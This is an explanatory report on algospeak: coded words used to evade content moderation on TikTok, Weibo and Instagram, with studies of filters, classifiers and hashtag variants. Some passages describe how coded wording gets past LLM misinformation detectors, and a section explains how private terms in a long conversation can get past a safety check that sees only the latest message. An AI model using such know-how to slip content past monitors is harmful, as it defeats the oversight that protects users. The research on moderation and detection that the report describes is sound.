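# Algospeak: coded words under content moderation, and private terms between people and AI assistants

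## What algospeak is and how moderation works

Algospeak is wording that people change to avoid automated moderation, real or imagined, while still being understood by others. The name blends "algorithm" and "speak" and became widely known in 2022, mostly in connection with the video platform TikTok. In content moderation, a platform removes, demotes, labels or demonetises posts under its rules. Sex educators and survivors of abuse use algospeak because they fear that software will mistake their posts for sexual or abusive content. Groups that promote anorexia or false claims about vaccines use it too.

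"Unalive" means "kill", a use that spread on TikTok. In a harmless sentence such as "In the last chapter the butler unalives the duke", a regular TikTok user will hardly notice the word. Someone who doesn't use the platform may never have seen it, but can work out its meaning from "un-", "alive" and the context. A keyword filter is a program that acts on posts containing listed strings of characters. A filter that searches for "kill" and "murder" lets the sentence through. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to break a rule. Its estimate for this sentence depends partly on whether "unalive" appeared in those examples and how the people who labelled them interpreted it.

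### How a filter and a classifier decide

The keyword filter is the simpler of the two programs. It compares each post with a list of words and takes an action chosen by the operator when it finds a match. A list that contains "kill" will catch the word in a threat, a film review or a remark about having time to kill, and a carelessly written filter will also catch "skill". It will miss "k1ll" until someone adds that string to the list. Platforms rarely publish these lists, but a 2022 investigation by the German broadcasters NDR and WDR and the news programme tagesschau concluded that TikTok was apparently using automatic filters on at least 20 words (cited in Blažević and Žuvela Blažević, 2025, *Insights into Algospeak and Sensitive Language on TikTok*).

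A classifier learns from labeled examples instead of a handwritten list of words. People label thousands of posts as breaking a rule or not, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, every word has a weight. The program adds up the weights of the words in a post to get a sum *s*, then converts it into a probability that the post breaks the rule, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If "kill" has a weight of 2.5 and the rest of a sentence adds up to −0.5, the sum is 2 and the probability is about 0.88. Replacing "kill" with a word that never occurred in training, and so has no weight, lowers the sum to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. If the platform acts on anything above 0.8, the second version stays up.

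Larger classifiers also use word order and context, so a single unfamiliar word is less likely to mislead them. Still, *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024) points out that material unlike the training examples can mislead any such classifier, and that users know this. For *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to detect coded language and tested them only on posts collected with keywords absent from the training set. Both were right about 68% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right about 55% of the time, because that share of the posts contained no coded language. The words around an unfamiliar code do carry information, but these classifiers used little of it.

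Large platforms use both software and people to moderate posts. According to TikTok's guidelines, as quoted by Blažević and Žuvela Blažević, an automated system reviews every post and either removes suspected violations or passes them to a human moderator. The company reported removing 150 million videos between July and September 2024, including 120 million that automated systems had flagged.

Removal is the most visible outcome. A platform can also demote a post, so that recommendation software shows it to fewer people, or demonetise it, which cuts off the creator's advertising income. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) counts both as content moderation. In a shadow ban, the platform shows an account's posts to fewer people without disclosing it. Leerssen, in *An end to shadow banning?*, defines the practice by its secrecy, because people cannot detect it as they would a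 deleted video or a suspended account.

The Amsterdam District Court found that X, formerly Twitter, had shadow banned a user by restricting the visibility of their posts without the clear statement of reasons that the EU's Digital Services Act requires, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. British users may have less protection because the Online Safety Act lacks the same procedural safeguards, as Horten (2024) notes in *Shadow bans*.

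A creator whose views collapse usually has no authority to ask for the reason, and the graph looks the same whether the video was dull or secretly penalised. The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) links this ambiguity to widespread self-censorship. In *Among the New Words*, Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) describe how creators, with no public list to check a script against, avoid the obvious words and then the neighbouring ones too, just in case. The definition of algospeak therefore has to include responses to imagined moderation, since a word can be algospeak even if no filter ever looked for the word it replaces.

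### Hiding from machines, and other senses of the word

People disguised their speech long before online platforms existed. Thieves used cant, and gay men in Britain used Polari, a slang that let them talk in public without outsiders following. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, argue that algospeak reverses the aim, since its users want to exclude machines and be understood by as many people as possible. Hughes and colleagues see less of a contrast. They compare algospeak with Polari and thieves' cant, and write that it too includes some people and excludes others. Both descriptions can fit the same word, since someone may choose it to get past software and unintentionally lose readers who have never seen it.

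Fillies and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. Let *d* be how heavily the writer has altered a text, *U(d)* the share of readers who still recover the meaning, and *D(d)* the probability that a detector flags it. The writer's best choice is the *d* that maximizes *U(d)* × (1 − *D(d)*). To illustrate with invented figures, a light respelling that 95% of readers follow and the detector catches 80% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. A bolder one that 80% follow and the detector catches 30% of the time scores 0.56. A cipher that only 10% follow and the detector never catches scores 0.10, which makes it a poor choice for a creator who depends on views, though it would have suited thieves.

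Adam Aleksic, who makes videos about language as Etymology Nerd, defines algospeak broadly in his 2025 book *Algospeak*, as any language change driven mainly by the constraints of digital platforms. By that definition, "goblincore", a label creators adopt to reach the right audience, is algospeak just as "unalive" is. Brett Cumming, reviewing the book in the *Asian Journal of Applied Linguistics*, objected that such a broad definition can include changes with ordinary social causes. Aleksic also uses a narrower sense, defining algospeak in the WILL interview *From cool to selfie to slay* as "speech used to evade algorithmic censorship". The rest of this report uses the narrow sense, because terms like "goblincore" are of little help in understanding how monitoring fails.

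### Seven ways to change a word

Fillies and Paschke sorted algospeak into seven classes, starting from a list of 70 terms. Other researchers had gathered the terms from news articles and social media in June 2022 and checked them in interviews with 19 TikTok creators. Fillies and Paschke dropped one term because it had no clear meaning. The remaining 69 included 21 emoji, 17 respellings that produce no existing word, and only three paraphrases. The table gives an example of each class. Its last column is not part of their scheme but is relevant to what a filter can do.

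| Class | Example | Meaning | Does the form have another common use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown spelling | seggs | sex | No |
| Known spelling | corn | porn | Yes |
| Abbreviation | SA | sexual assault | Yes, such as South Africa |
| Picture | corn emoji | porn | Yes |
| Paraphrase | unalive | kill | Hardly any |
| Repurposed word | accountant | sex worker | Yes |
| Similar sound | not see | Nazi | Yes |

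Fillies and Paschke acknowledge that their classes overlap. The corn emoji only makes sense to someone who already knows the code word "corn", and "le dollar bean" is the spelling "le$bean" read aloud. Firoozfar and colleagues use a finer scheme of 11 classes. They found 1,737 coded expressions in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and 257 of these expressions combined two or more mechanisms.

### Changed form and changed meaning

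Algospeak includes two kinds of coded word, which people often confuse. The first kind changes a word's form but keeps its meaning. "Seggs", for example, means "sex", and a reader can work that out by saying it aloud. The second kind gives an existing word a new meaning, as when people use "accountant" to mean "sex worker". A reader can't get this meaning from the spelling, and has to know it already or guess it from the rest of the post.

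A code word is an ordinary word given a second meaning that only some readers know. A dog whistle is an expression that sounds harmless to most people but carries a further, often hateful, message to an in-group. Both are related to semantic drift, a change over time in what a word is used to mean, though most drift is unplanned and has nothing to do with moderation.

Code words can also mislead people who don't know them. In early 2023 the actress Julia Fox left an unsympathetic comment under a TikTok post about "mascara", not knowing that the word there referred to sexual abuse, and later apologised. Journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle put symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words on TikTok but avoid substitutes such as "accountant", because these can be specific to one language or group, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*.

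A list of banned words works much better against "seggs" than against "accountant". Moderators can spot "seggs" because it is in no dictionary, and banning it affects few innocent posts because few people write it to mean anything else. A program can even undo many respellings before it checks the list, by turning "$" back into "s" and "1" into "i". But "accountant" doesn't stand out, swapping letters doesn't decode it, and banning it would also catch posts about real accountants. If one in a thousand posts that mention an accountant uses the coded sense, the ban would catch 999 innocent posts for each coded one.

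"Corn" is a borderline case. Fillies and Paschke class it as a change of spelling because "porn" is still recognisable in it, but a filter that lists "corn" will also take down recipes. How well a word filter works depends on whether the new form already has other uses. "Unalive" had practically none, so a word list could deal with it fairly easily once a moderator knew about it.

Experiments with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, support the same conclusion. Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19, altered up to about half the words in each by one of the seven methods, and asked seven models whether the altered sentences were misinformation. It took an average of 2.7 code words, or 4.4 paraphrases, to get half the sentences past GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. Even at the heaviest level of alteration, the model flagged over 80% of the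 sentences altered with unknown spellings.

But the code words also made the text harder to understand. When the researchers asked the same model to restore the original wording, a single code word lowered its success rate to 40%. The readers in this test were all models, and a researcher had made the substitutions by hand. A community that has used a code word for months would presumably understand it better.

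Firoozfar and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on real posts. Without any description of how coded language works, it detected 79.5% of the posts that contained altered spelling and 56.2% of those that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning. A prompt that explained the mechanisms raised these figures to 94.0% and 71.1%. Some changes of form were almost as hard to detect as new meanings. Without the explanation, the model detected only 64.7% of posts with sound-based substitutions and 59.2% of posts with shortened forms.

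### Whether meanings move faster than rules

A code word on a public platform has to spread before it is useful, and moderators can see it too. This can offset users' advantage in speed, since a group can agree on a new meaning overnight while a platform needs weeks to rewrite a policy or retrain a classifier. After the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, some people began offering "camping" trips as code for help with getting an abortion in another state. The scholar Kari Nixon, quoted by Hughes and colleagues, replied, "A code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is." Finding out which side is faster requires looking at actual cases to see how long a word took to catch on, how soon the platform noticed, and what people did next.

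The same question comes up on a much smaller scale when one person talks at length with an AI assistant. Fillies and colleagues expect readers to tolerate more disguise when they have more common ground, which is the knowledge that the parties to a conversation share and know they share. In their account, those parties can be people or language models. For example, someone who has spent an evening plotting a crime novel with an assistant may write "do the garden scene again, but slower", and both can use "the garden scene" for a poisoning that neither has named for an hour.

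"The garden scene" has become a convention, a phrase that partners keep using because each expects the other to understand it. It is also a private term, because its meaning was settled between one person and one assistant. A safety check that receives only the latest message is an overhearer, since it gets the words without having taken part in the conversation. Its policy may cover "poisoning" in general terms and still not match anything in the message. One large difference from TikTok is that nobody in this example is trying to hide anything. Another is that "accountant" had to reach thousands of strangers before it worked, while only the assistant has to understand "the garden scene."

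## Keyword filters, leetspeak and Chinese homophones, to 2015

Writers were disguising their meaning from hostile human readers long before they had to get past software. In nineteenth-century Russia, authors facing state censorship expressed political criticism through fables and hints, which the satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin called Aesopian language. A censor might well guess the meaning but find little in the wording to object to. Polari kept outsiders from understanding a conversation and also let strangers recognize each other as members of the same group. The first coded spellings on computers were partly a way to get past hostile readers and partly a way to recognize fellow members of a group.

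### Leetspeak

Leetspeak replaces letters with digits and symbols that look similar, so that "leet", short for "elite", becomes "1337". It began in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, computers that people dialled into by telephone to swap files and messages. A user with "elite" status on a board could open folders, games and chat rooms that other users could not. According to one theory, people invented the spellings to get past text filters that operators had set up to discourage talk of forbidden topics such as hacking.

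Much of leetspeak makes little sense as disguise, though. Operators had no reason to ban "noob", a word for a newcomer, but people still wrote "n00b" because the spelling showed that they weren't newcomers themselves. Leetspeak also had practical uses, such as registering "C@7L0vr" when the username "CatLover" was taken.

Leetspeak still caused problems for filters. If each letter of a five-letter word can be written as itself or as any of three substitutes, the word has 4⁵ = 1,024 spellings, far too many to list by hand for every banned word. It is easier to change the substitutes back to letters before checking the word, which takes a table of only 15 entries. But "1" can stand for either I or L, so the program has to try both readings, and it will also try them on real digits in prices and dates.

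### How string matching goes wrong

Suppose a filter's list contains "ass" and a post contains "class". The program compares "ass" with each run of three letters in the post, without checking where words begin or what they mean. In "class", it finds no match at "cla" or "las", then finds one at "ass". It then does whatever the operator chose, such as rejecting the post or covering the letters with asterisks.

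A filter that searches for the string "ass" blocks "class" and misses "a$$". Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. If the filter counts a match only when it has a space or punctuation mark on each side, it lets "class" through, but also "a s s". If it removes all spaces before searching, it catches "a s s" but also blocks "as suspected". Early filters often blocked the name of Penistone, an English town. On a forum for players of the game *Myst*, the filter turned "manuscript" into "m****cript", and members adopted the mangled word as a substitute swear word.

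One of these repairs doesn't work in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so a program can't check for a space on each side. The characters 研究生命 mean "to research life", but the first three, 研究生, are the word for "graduate student". A filter that listed 研究生 would also match this phrase.

### Why Chinese suits substitution by sound

Mandarin has tens of thousands of characters but only about 400 pronunciations, according to Radio Free Asia (RFA), in *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words*. That count excludes tones, the changes of pitch that also distinguish syllables, but many characters share a tone as well as a syllable. One dictionary lists 149 characters for *yì* alone. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026) points out that writers can also alter how a character looks while readers still recognise its sound. Chinese speakers can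 often replace a word with a real one that sounds nearly the same, so the result looks like ordinary writing, whereas an English respelling such as "seggs" for "sex" is in no dictionary.

The best-known case began in 2004, when the Chinese Communist Party announced the goal of a "harmonious society". The government later cited this goal as a reason for internet censorship, and users began to say, sarcastically, that a deleted post had been "harmonised". When censors blocked that word too, users switched to another, and sometimes to a third.

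| Characters | Pronunciation | Literal meaning | Link to the word before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 和谐 | héxié | harmonious | |
| 河蟹 | héxiè | river crab | Nearly the same sound |
| 水产 | shuǐchǎn | aquatic product | Related meaning |

Someone who reads "river crab" aloud in Chinese will hear the pun on "harmonious", because the two words differ only in the tone of the second syllable. A keyword filter that compares characters will miss it, because the words have no characters in common. An operator could convert every post to its pronunciation first, but the filter would then also catch posts about real river crabs. It would still miss "aquatic product", which shares neither characters nor sound with "harmonious". People whose posts disappear still say they have been "river-crabbed", according to Michigan Public (2024), an American radio station.

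Other puns hid very little. The three characters for "grass mud horse" sound like a vulgar insult about someone's mother, and users turned the horse into a mythical animal resembling an alpaca. As with "n00b", they used the word in large part to be seen using it. Manya Koetse, a journalist whose article appears in Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*, wrote that everyone knew it was a rude gesture at the internet authorities.

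### What Weibo users did in 2013

Weibo, a site similar to Twitter, had about 500 million users at the end of 2012. For *Tweeting Under Pressure*, Chen, Zhang and Wilson tracked 280,250 of them for 44 days in spring 2013. They started with seven politically active celebrities, then added the accounts these celebrities followed and a large sample of people who had commented on their posts. A program collected 36.5 million posts and checked every two weeks for missing ones. Weibo showed different error messages for posts it had removed and posts that users had deleted themselves, which allowed the researchers to determine that the site had removed about 1%.

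Removal rates varied widely around that average. The researchers used software that groups words by how often they occur together, then picked 36 topics from its output that matched events in the news. They added one censored topic that the software had missed. Weibo had removed more than 5% of posts in only five of the 37 topics.

| Topic | Posts | Removed | Examples of substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
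| An official mocked for an expensive watch after an earthquake | 928 | 81.6% | "Lushan secretary", "brother no-watch" |
| A taxi driver who claimed to have met President Xi Jinping | about 2,000 | 36.2% | "Beijing taxi driver" |
| Rumours about bird flu | 394 | 20.0% | None |
| A young woman's death at a shopping mall | about 9,000 | 12.2% | "Girl from Anhui" |
| A White House petition about a poisoning case | about 26,000 | 5.8% | "US petition office" |

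In the first row, a single official's wristwatch drew the heaviest censorship in the sample. This fits poorly with an influential finding by King, Pan and Roberts, also from 2013. According to *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, they found that Chinese censors allow criticism of individual officials but suppress posts that could lead to collective action.

Chen and colleagues call the substitutes morphs. To find new ones, two native speakers went through the words typical of each topic, and the researchers discarded any substitute that people had used more than 100 times before the event. They found new morphs in 11 topics. In the two most censored topics, between 63% and 97% of posts and comments contained a morph, depending on the group of users. Morphs were rare in moderately censored topics.

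In the two most censored topics, people also used substitutes from the start, before there was any sign of censorship. At first the taxi driver's name and its substitute were equally popular. Ten hours after Weibo began removing posts with the name, use of the substitute rose sharply and use of the name fell. Chen and colleagues caution that they saw this pattern only once and that something else may have caused it.

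Only about 9% of users ever wrote both the original word and a morph, so the change came mainly from newcomers, who chose the morph when they joined. Comments may have helped them learn it by showing the morph alongside the original. In heavily censored topics, 44% of comments used a morph even when the post above them used the original word, compared with 10% in topics with little censorship.

Evading censorship may not have been the only reason people used morphs. The researchers never saw Weibo censor a comment for its content, and they found no user complaining that it had. Comments disappeared only if they were spam, contained a malicious link, or were attached to a post that disappeared. Yet morphs were more common in comments than in posts. Some commenters may have feared a filter that did not exist, which would still make their wording algospeak. Others may have liked the nicknames.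 In one uncensored topic, people used a new insult more often than the original words, which the researchers attributed to comedy.

The definition of a morph is also broad. It includes "Beijing taxi driver", which is a natural way to describe a man whose name most readers had never heard. In the bird flu topic, Weibo removed a fifth of the posts, but no morphs appeared. The link between censorship and substitution therefore depends heavily on two small topics.

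Some of the same study's conclusions about free discussion are encouraging, but the evidence for them is weaker. More people posted in topics with more censorship, but the correlation was weak (0.198 on a scale from −1 to 1). Posts per user fell as censorship rose, until the researchers adjusted for removed posts that their program had probably missed. They also acknowledge that even more people might have posted if Weibo had removed nothing.

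### Recovering the person behind a nickname

In 2014, puns about the general Xu Caihou began to spread minutes after the Communist Party announced that it had expelled him. Zhou reported in *His codename is 'thick'* that internet users called him "thick" and the fallen politician Bo Xilai "thin". The last character of Xu's name means "thick", and Bo's surname can mean "thin". Neither nickname would stand out in a list of words, but a program can sometimes identify a nickname from the words around it.

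In *Resolving Entity Morphs in Censored Data* (2013), Huang and colleagues used a graph, a network of linked items, to find the original word behind a new morph. Such methods are based on the idea that a nickname tends to occur with the same words as the name it replaces. If posts about "thick" suddenly mention a general and an expulsion on the same day that news reports about Xu Caihou do, he becomes a strong candidate. The program ranks candidates by how well their surrounding words match those of the nickname.

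You et al. (2018) consider this the first study of the problem, but note that its method needed a lot of human-labelled data. Later systems relied more on context and on the components of Chinese characters. Any such method still needs enough posts that use the nickname to compare, and by the time those posts exist, many readers already know it.

### The cost of blocking an ordinary word

A censor who identifies a code word still has to decide what to do about it. In February 2018 the Communist Party proposed to abolish the limit of two presidential terms, and critics joked that Xi was becoming an emperor. In Chinese, "boarding a plane" sounds the same as "ascending the throne". Weibo stopped regular users from posting the phrase, along with "migration" and "I disagree", according to a report quoted in Language Log's *The letter \* has bee\* ba\*\*ed in Chi\*a*. China also censored a single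 letter, according to the headline of Axios' *China censored the letter "N" after Xi backlash on social media* (2018).

As with "accountant", banning such a phrase in a normal week would remove far more innocent posts than coded ones. But that proportion can change overnight. If one in three posts about boarding a plane on the day of the announcement is a joke about the throne, the ban removes only two ordinary posts for each joke, and a censor may consider it reasonable for a few days. Users have a reason to choose common words, because banning them would usually remove many innocent posts.

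They did so again in 2022, when depositors in Henan province protested because banks had locked them out of their accounts. Censors were removing posts about Henan, so people wrote "Holland", which sounds similar in Chinese. They then called the provincial capital "Amsterdam" and bank deposits "tulips". Those two words sound nothing like the ones they replaced, and readers could work them out only after understanding "Holland".

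That July, Weibo announced a campaign against homophones and "misspelled" words used to spread harmful information. It promised to refine its keyword model, encouraged people to write standard characters, and asked them to report violations. RFA, citing the political analyst Wu Zuolai, linked the campaign to the Henan protests and Shanghai's COVID-19 lockdown. Asking for standard characters does little to stop the use of "Holland", which users had spelled correctly.

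Censors have easier options than blocking posts. A site can allow a word in posts but return no results for searches on it. Weibo did this with many political terms and lifted some of the search blocks in 2013, though *China: Keywords Unblocked in Weibo* (Global Voices, 2013) relayed a warning that it still had many other ways to screen messages. A site can also penalize accounts after they post. Under rules that Weibo introduced in May 2012, an account lost credit for each violation and was permanently closed when its credit reached zero. One reader of Language Log asked whether someone who posts sedition under their own name has really beaten the state if the state takes a week to notice. A code word that gets past the filter protects the post for a time but may not protect its author.

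Censors do not all work from the same list. *根据相关法律法规和政策,部分搜索结果未予显示* (2013), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a comparison of the keyword lists in two chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC. Only 3% of the words appeared in both, which strongly suggests that each company compiled its own list. A substitute that worked in one program might therefore fail in the other.

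People kept substituting words even when the lists of censored terms were long. By 2014 the researcher Jason Q. Ng had counted 64 censored terms related to the Tiananmen massacre of 4 June 1989, including respellings of "six four", the usual Chinese name for the date. People also wrote "May 35th", counting past the end of May to reach 4 June.

### Coded words on Chinese platforms now

China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, reports that more obscure nicknames for Xi Jinping replace older ones, such as "Winnie the Pooh", as those are censored and fall out of use. Fewer readers understand each new name. One replacement is ↗↘↗, for the rising, falling and rising tones of his name. Another is "n-butane", a chemical whose structural diagram is a zigzag of three lines that resembles those arrows.

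The vocabulary seems steadier elsewhere. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos that Douyin and Kwai had recommended to teenagers. It identified 13 types of coded term, which it described as stable euphemisms that the community recognises. Censors watch for leaders' nicknames far more closely than for teenage slang, which may explain the difference.

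Substitution by sound is now only a small part of the coded abuse that researchers detect on Weibo. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied insults among fans of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. Of the distinct toxic expressions their software found on Weibo, 39.89% were coded, compared with 22.77% on the mostly English-language Reddit. Slang and memes made up 26.49% of the Weibo expressions. Substituted characters and symbols made up 5.03%, compared with 0.33% on Reddit, which fits the idea that Chinese lends itself to such substitutions. The figures include only expressions the software detected as toxic, so they leave out the best disguises. They also don't separate slang used to evade moderation from slang used to show membership of a group.

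Software still has difficulty detecting sound-alikes. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real comments from the Chinese platform RedNote in which words had been replaced with others that sound similar. Half of the comments were offensive. One reads "This building is sheltered from the wind", but read aloud it sounds like a crude way of saying that some idiot has gone crazy. GPT-4o analysed the sentence step by step and classified it as an ordinary description. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, found 54% of the offensive comments. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the pronunciation along with the characters, it missed 125 of the 250 offensive comments, down from 141. All the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones, but the modest gain suggests that lacking the pronunciation was only part of the difficulty.

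People also write this way where no Chinese censor is involved. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps. The phrase in their title comes from *bù hǎo chī*, "not tasty", which sounds like the words for "newspaper" and "eat" when said quickly. Such reviews let a customer warn other Chinese speakers, while a restaurant owner who relies on machine translation sees nonsense or even praise. Only 19 of the 5,391 restaurant reviews that the researchers first read were coded. In a larger collection that they built by searching for coded phrases, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, flagged 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded.

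## Instagram's ban on eating-disorder hashtags, 2012 to 2017

In April 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for certain hashtags that people used to promote anorexia and bulimia. A hashtag is a word marked with "#" that strangers can search for to find each other's posts on a subject. People began to respell the blocked tags, as users of leetspeak had done with other words, and by late 2014 there were hundreds of variants. Two studies counted the variants and looked at who used them. The university behind the first study announced that the ban had made matters worse, but that is much harder to establish than the respelling.

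### What Instagram changed

In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an exposé of Tumblr blogs that shared "thinspiration", images of very thin people meant to encourage weight loss. By May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had all announced measures against posts that promoted eating disorders, as Gerrard (2018) recounts in *Beyond the hashtag*. Instagram said it would disable, without warning, accounts that urged people to embrace an eating disorder. Its new rule still allowed posts that raised awareness or supported recovery, according to The Next Web's *Instagram restricts 'thinspiration' hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012).

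Instagram stopped showing search results for some of the tags, although people could still add them to posts. It kept others searchable but added a notice about graphic content and links to organisations that offer help.

Tags were a convenient target because users had already labelled their own pictures. A photograph of a thin model might come from a fashion advertisement or from an account that encourages starvation, and neither software nor a moderator with a few seconds to decide can easily tell which. But banning tags only affects posts that use them. Time's *Instagram Bans Thinspo Content* pointed out that many such photographs had no relevant tag, and that at least one closely related tag still returned results.

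### Collecting posts from behind the block

The block also hindered researchers. For *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) set out to study how people who promoted eating disorders had reacted to the block, but in late 2014 Instagram's data service wouldn't return posts for many of the relevant tags. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) reused the data in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* and describe how the team got around this.

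The team collected for 30 days posts with any of nine related tags that Instagram had left open. From these posts, they listed the 222 most popular tags connected with eating disorders. They removed ambiguous tags, such as "fat", and tags about recovery, which left 72 to search with. After excluding posts with a recovery tag, they had 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014.

The researchers then checked the 200 most popular tags in this collection by hand and found 17 that Instagram had either blocked or put behind a warning. For each of these root tags, they wrote search patterns that allowed some letters to vary, then judged by hand which matches were versions of the root. They found 672 variants, an average of about 40 per root, including 107 for one root.

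About 2.4 million posts carried a root or a variant, and 51% carried a variant without any root. In Georgia Tech's press release about the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, Chancellor said that people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms". That can't be true of all 17 roots over the whole period, since nearly half the posts carried one. But the count includes the 15 months before the ban and tags that only had a warning.

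Posts with the new tags received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, thought Instagram's search had contributed to the extra attention. Before the ban, a search brought up only the tag a person was looking for, but afterwards it brought up dozens of similar ones that Instagram hadn't blocked.

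### Measuring how far a spelling has moved

Stewart and colleagues examined whether the variants were also moving further from the original words. They used edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one string into another.

Their example starts from "anorexia". Changing "x" to "k" gives "anorekia", inserting an "s" gives "anoreksia", and changing "i" to "y" gives "anoreksya". No shorter sequence of changes works, so the distance is 3. "Anarexia" has a distance of 1.

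The measure treats all changes alike, even though some disguise a word much more than others. For example, "anoreksya" still sounds like "anorexia" when read aloud. Weighting the changes differently made little difference to the researchers' results.

Edit distance would also make a poor filter. One of the 17 roots had only three letters, so if Instagram had blocked everything within three edits of a root, it would have blocked every three-letter word.

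| Edit distance | Roots with such variants | Different variants | Share of posts with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 15 | 221 | 2.07% |
| 3 | 15 | 108 | 9.60% |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 10.4% |

Some of these variants were probably not disguises. The three most common at distance 1 included "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", an ordinary adjective and plural. At the other end of the table, 50 variants appeared in five times as many posts as the 221 variants at distance 2. The most common variant at distance 3 was a blocked phrase with three digits added, and the two most common at distance 4 were the same string with an underscore added.

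Over time, variants became more frequent and more distant from the original spellings. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to the odds of a variant, meaning the probability that a post has one divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of a variant at distance 4 grew roughly six- to eightfold each year, while the odds of one at distance 1 fell slightly. Much of this apparent steady movement away from the original spellings may be the spread of one popular tag, since so few tags dominate the most distant group.

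### Newcomers and regulars

Stewart and colleagues counted people as newcomers for the ten weeks after their first post in the collection, and as regulars after that. Newcomers used variants more than regulars did, especially the deepest ones. As people stayed, they gradually moved back towards the standard spellings.

Variant use therefore rose across the community while falling among individual members, and the model's coefficients indicate roughly how fast. If two people have been posting for the same length of time and have the same length of time left before they stop, but one is posting a year later than the other, the later one's odds of using a variant are about 32% higher. For a single person, each week adds 0.0053 to the logarithm of the odds because the date is later, but subtracts 0.0046 because the person has been there longer and another 0.0029 because less time remains before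 they stop. The net change of −0.0022 a week lowers that person's odds by about 11% over a year. Variants still became more common overall because each wave of newcomers was more likely to use them from the start than the wave before.

Instagram users dropped the words that were current when they joined, but earlier research had found that people on beer forums kept theirs as fashions changed. On Weibo in 2013, too, newcomers had done most of the switching to substitutes.

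Newcomers who went on to stay for at least ten weeks were about 5% more likely to use a variant than those who soon left. This small difference fits the idea that people adopted an extreme spelling to show that they belonged. Stewart and colleagues also suggest that some wanted to claim a new tag as their own.

Their third explanation would change the meaning of the finding. Instagram was closing accounts, and a person who opened a new one would look like a newcomer in the data. Someone who had just lost an account would also have good reason to choose a more heavily disguised tag. The researchers couldn't see when an account had been created or whether its owner had had an earlier one, so some of the apparent newcomers may have been among the community's most experienced members.

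### Did the ban make things worse?

Twitter had no such ban, which makes it a useful comparison. Stewart and colleagues examined 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained one of the same roots or variants. Only 608 of them (15.0%) had a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts, and 23 of those 608 had a variant more than one edit away from its root.

Part of that gap may come from how the researchers collected the posts. They could search Twitter for the roots directly, but on Instagram they had to rely on tags that still worked, so they could easily miss a post whose only relevant tag was blocked. The change over time on each site is better evidence. After the ban, the share of posts with variants rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but showed no statistically significant change on Twitter. The Twitter sample is small and covers only three months before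 the ban. Even so, a general fashion for odd spellings would not easily explain a rise on Instagram alone, and the ban very probably caused much of that rise.

The size of the jump also suggests that variants were common on Instagram before April 2012. Some were probably ordinary words like "bulimic", and others may have been playful or a way to stand out.

The data on likes and comments don't show whether the ban did harm, because they compare posts with variant tags to posts with the original tags, not the community before the ban to the community after it. From this comparison, Georgia Tech wrote in a press release that the new words drove up participation and support by as much as 30%, and ended the headline with "It Makes It Worse". People who used variants may have had more followers, or more devoted ones, regardless of which tags they used.

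Stewart and colleagues compared posts by the same person and found that those with more heavily altered hashtags got slightly more likes. If their coefficient measures the change in the logarithm of likes, each extra edit to a tag was associated with about 1.3% more likes, so a post with a tag four edits from its root would get roughly 5% more than a post with no variant. They found no significant link between edits and comments.

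The more troubled content is similarly hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people post about eating disorders and 20 of them are severely ill. If the ban leads 50 of the others to stop posting, the severely ill go from 20% of the group to 40%, and the average post becomes much darker even though nobody's health has changed. The ban may also have made people worse by cutting them off from others who were less ill. The posts would look much the same in either case.

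The data contain very little information about people who left. The researchers collected the posts in late 2014, so they couldn't have found posts from accounts that Instagram had already closed. They had also removed posts with recovery tags, and so lost any sign that a person had turned from promoting anorexia to recovering from it. They couldn't count the teenagers who searched for a blocked tag in 2013, found nothing and stopped looking, who were arguably the people the ban could help most. Measuring its effect on them would require a comparable group of Instagram users who never faced the ban, followed over the same years, with some measure of their health. Twitter can stand in for that group when studying spelling but not harm.

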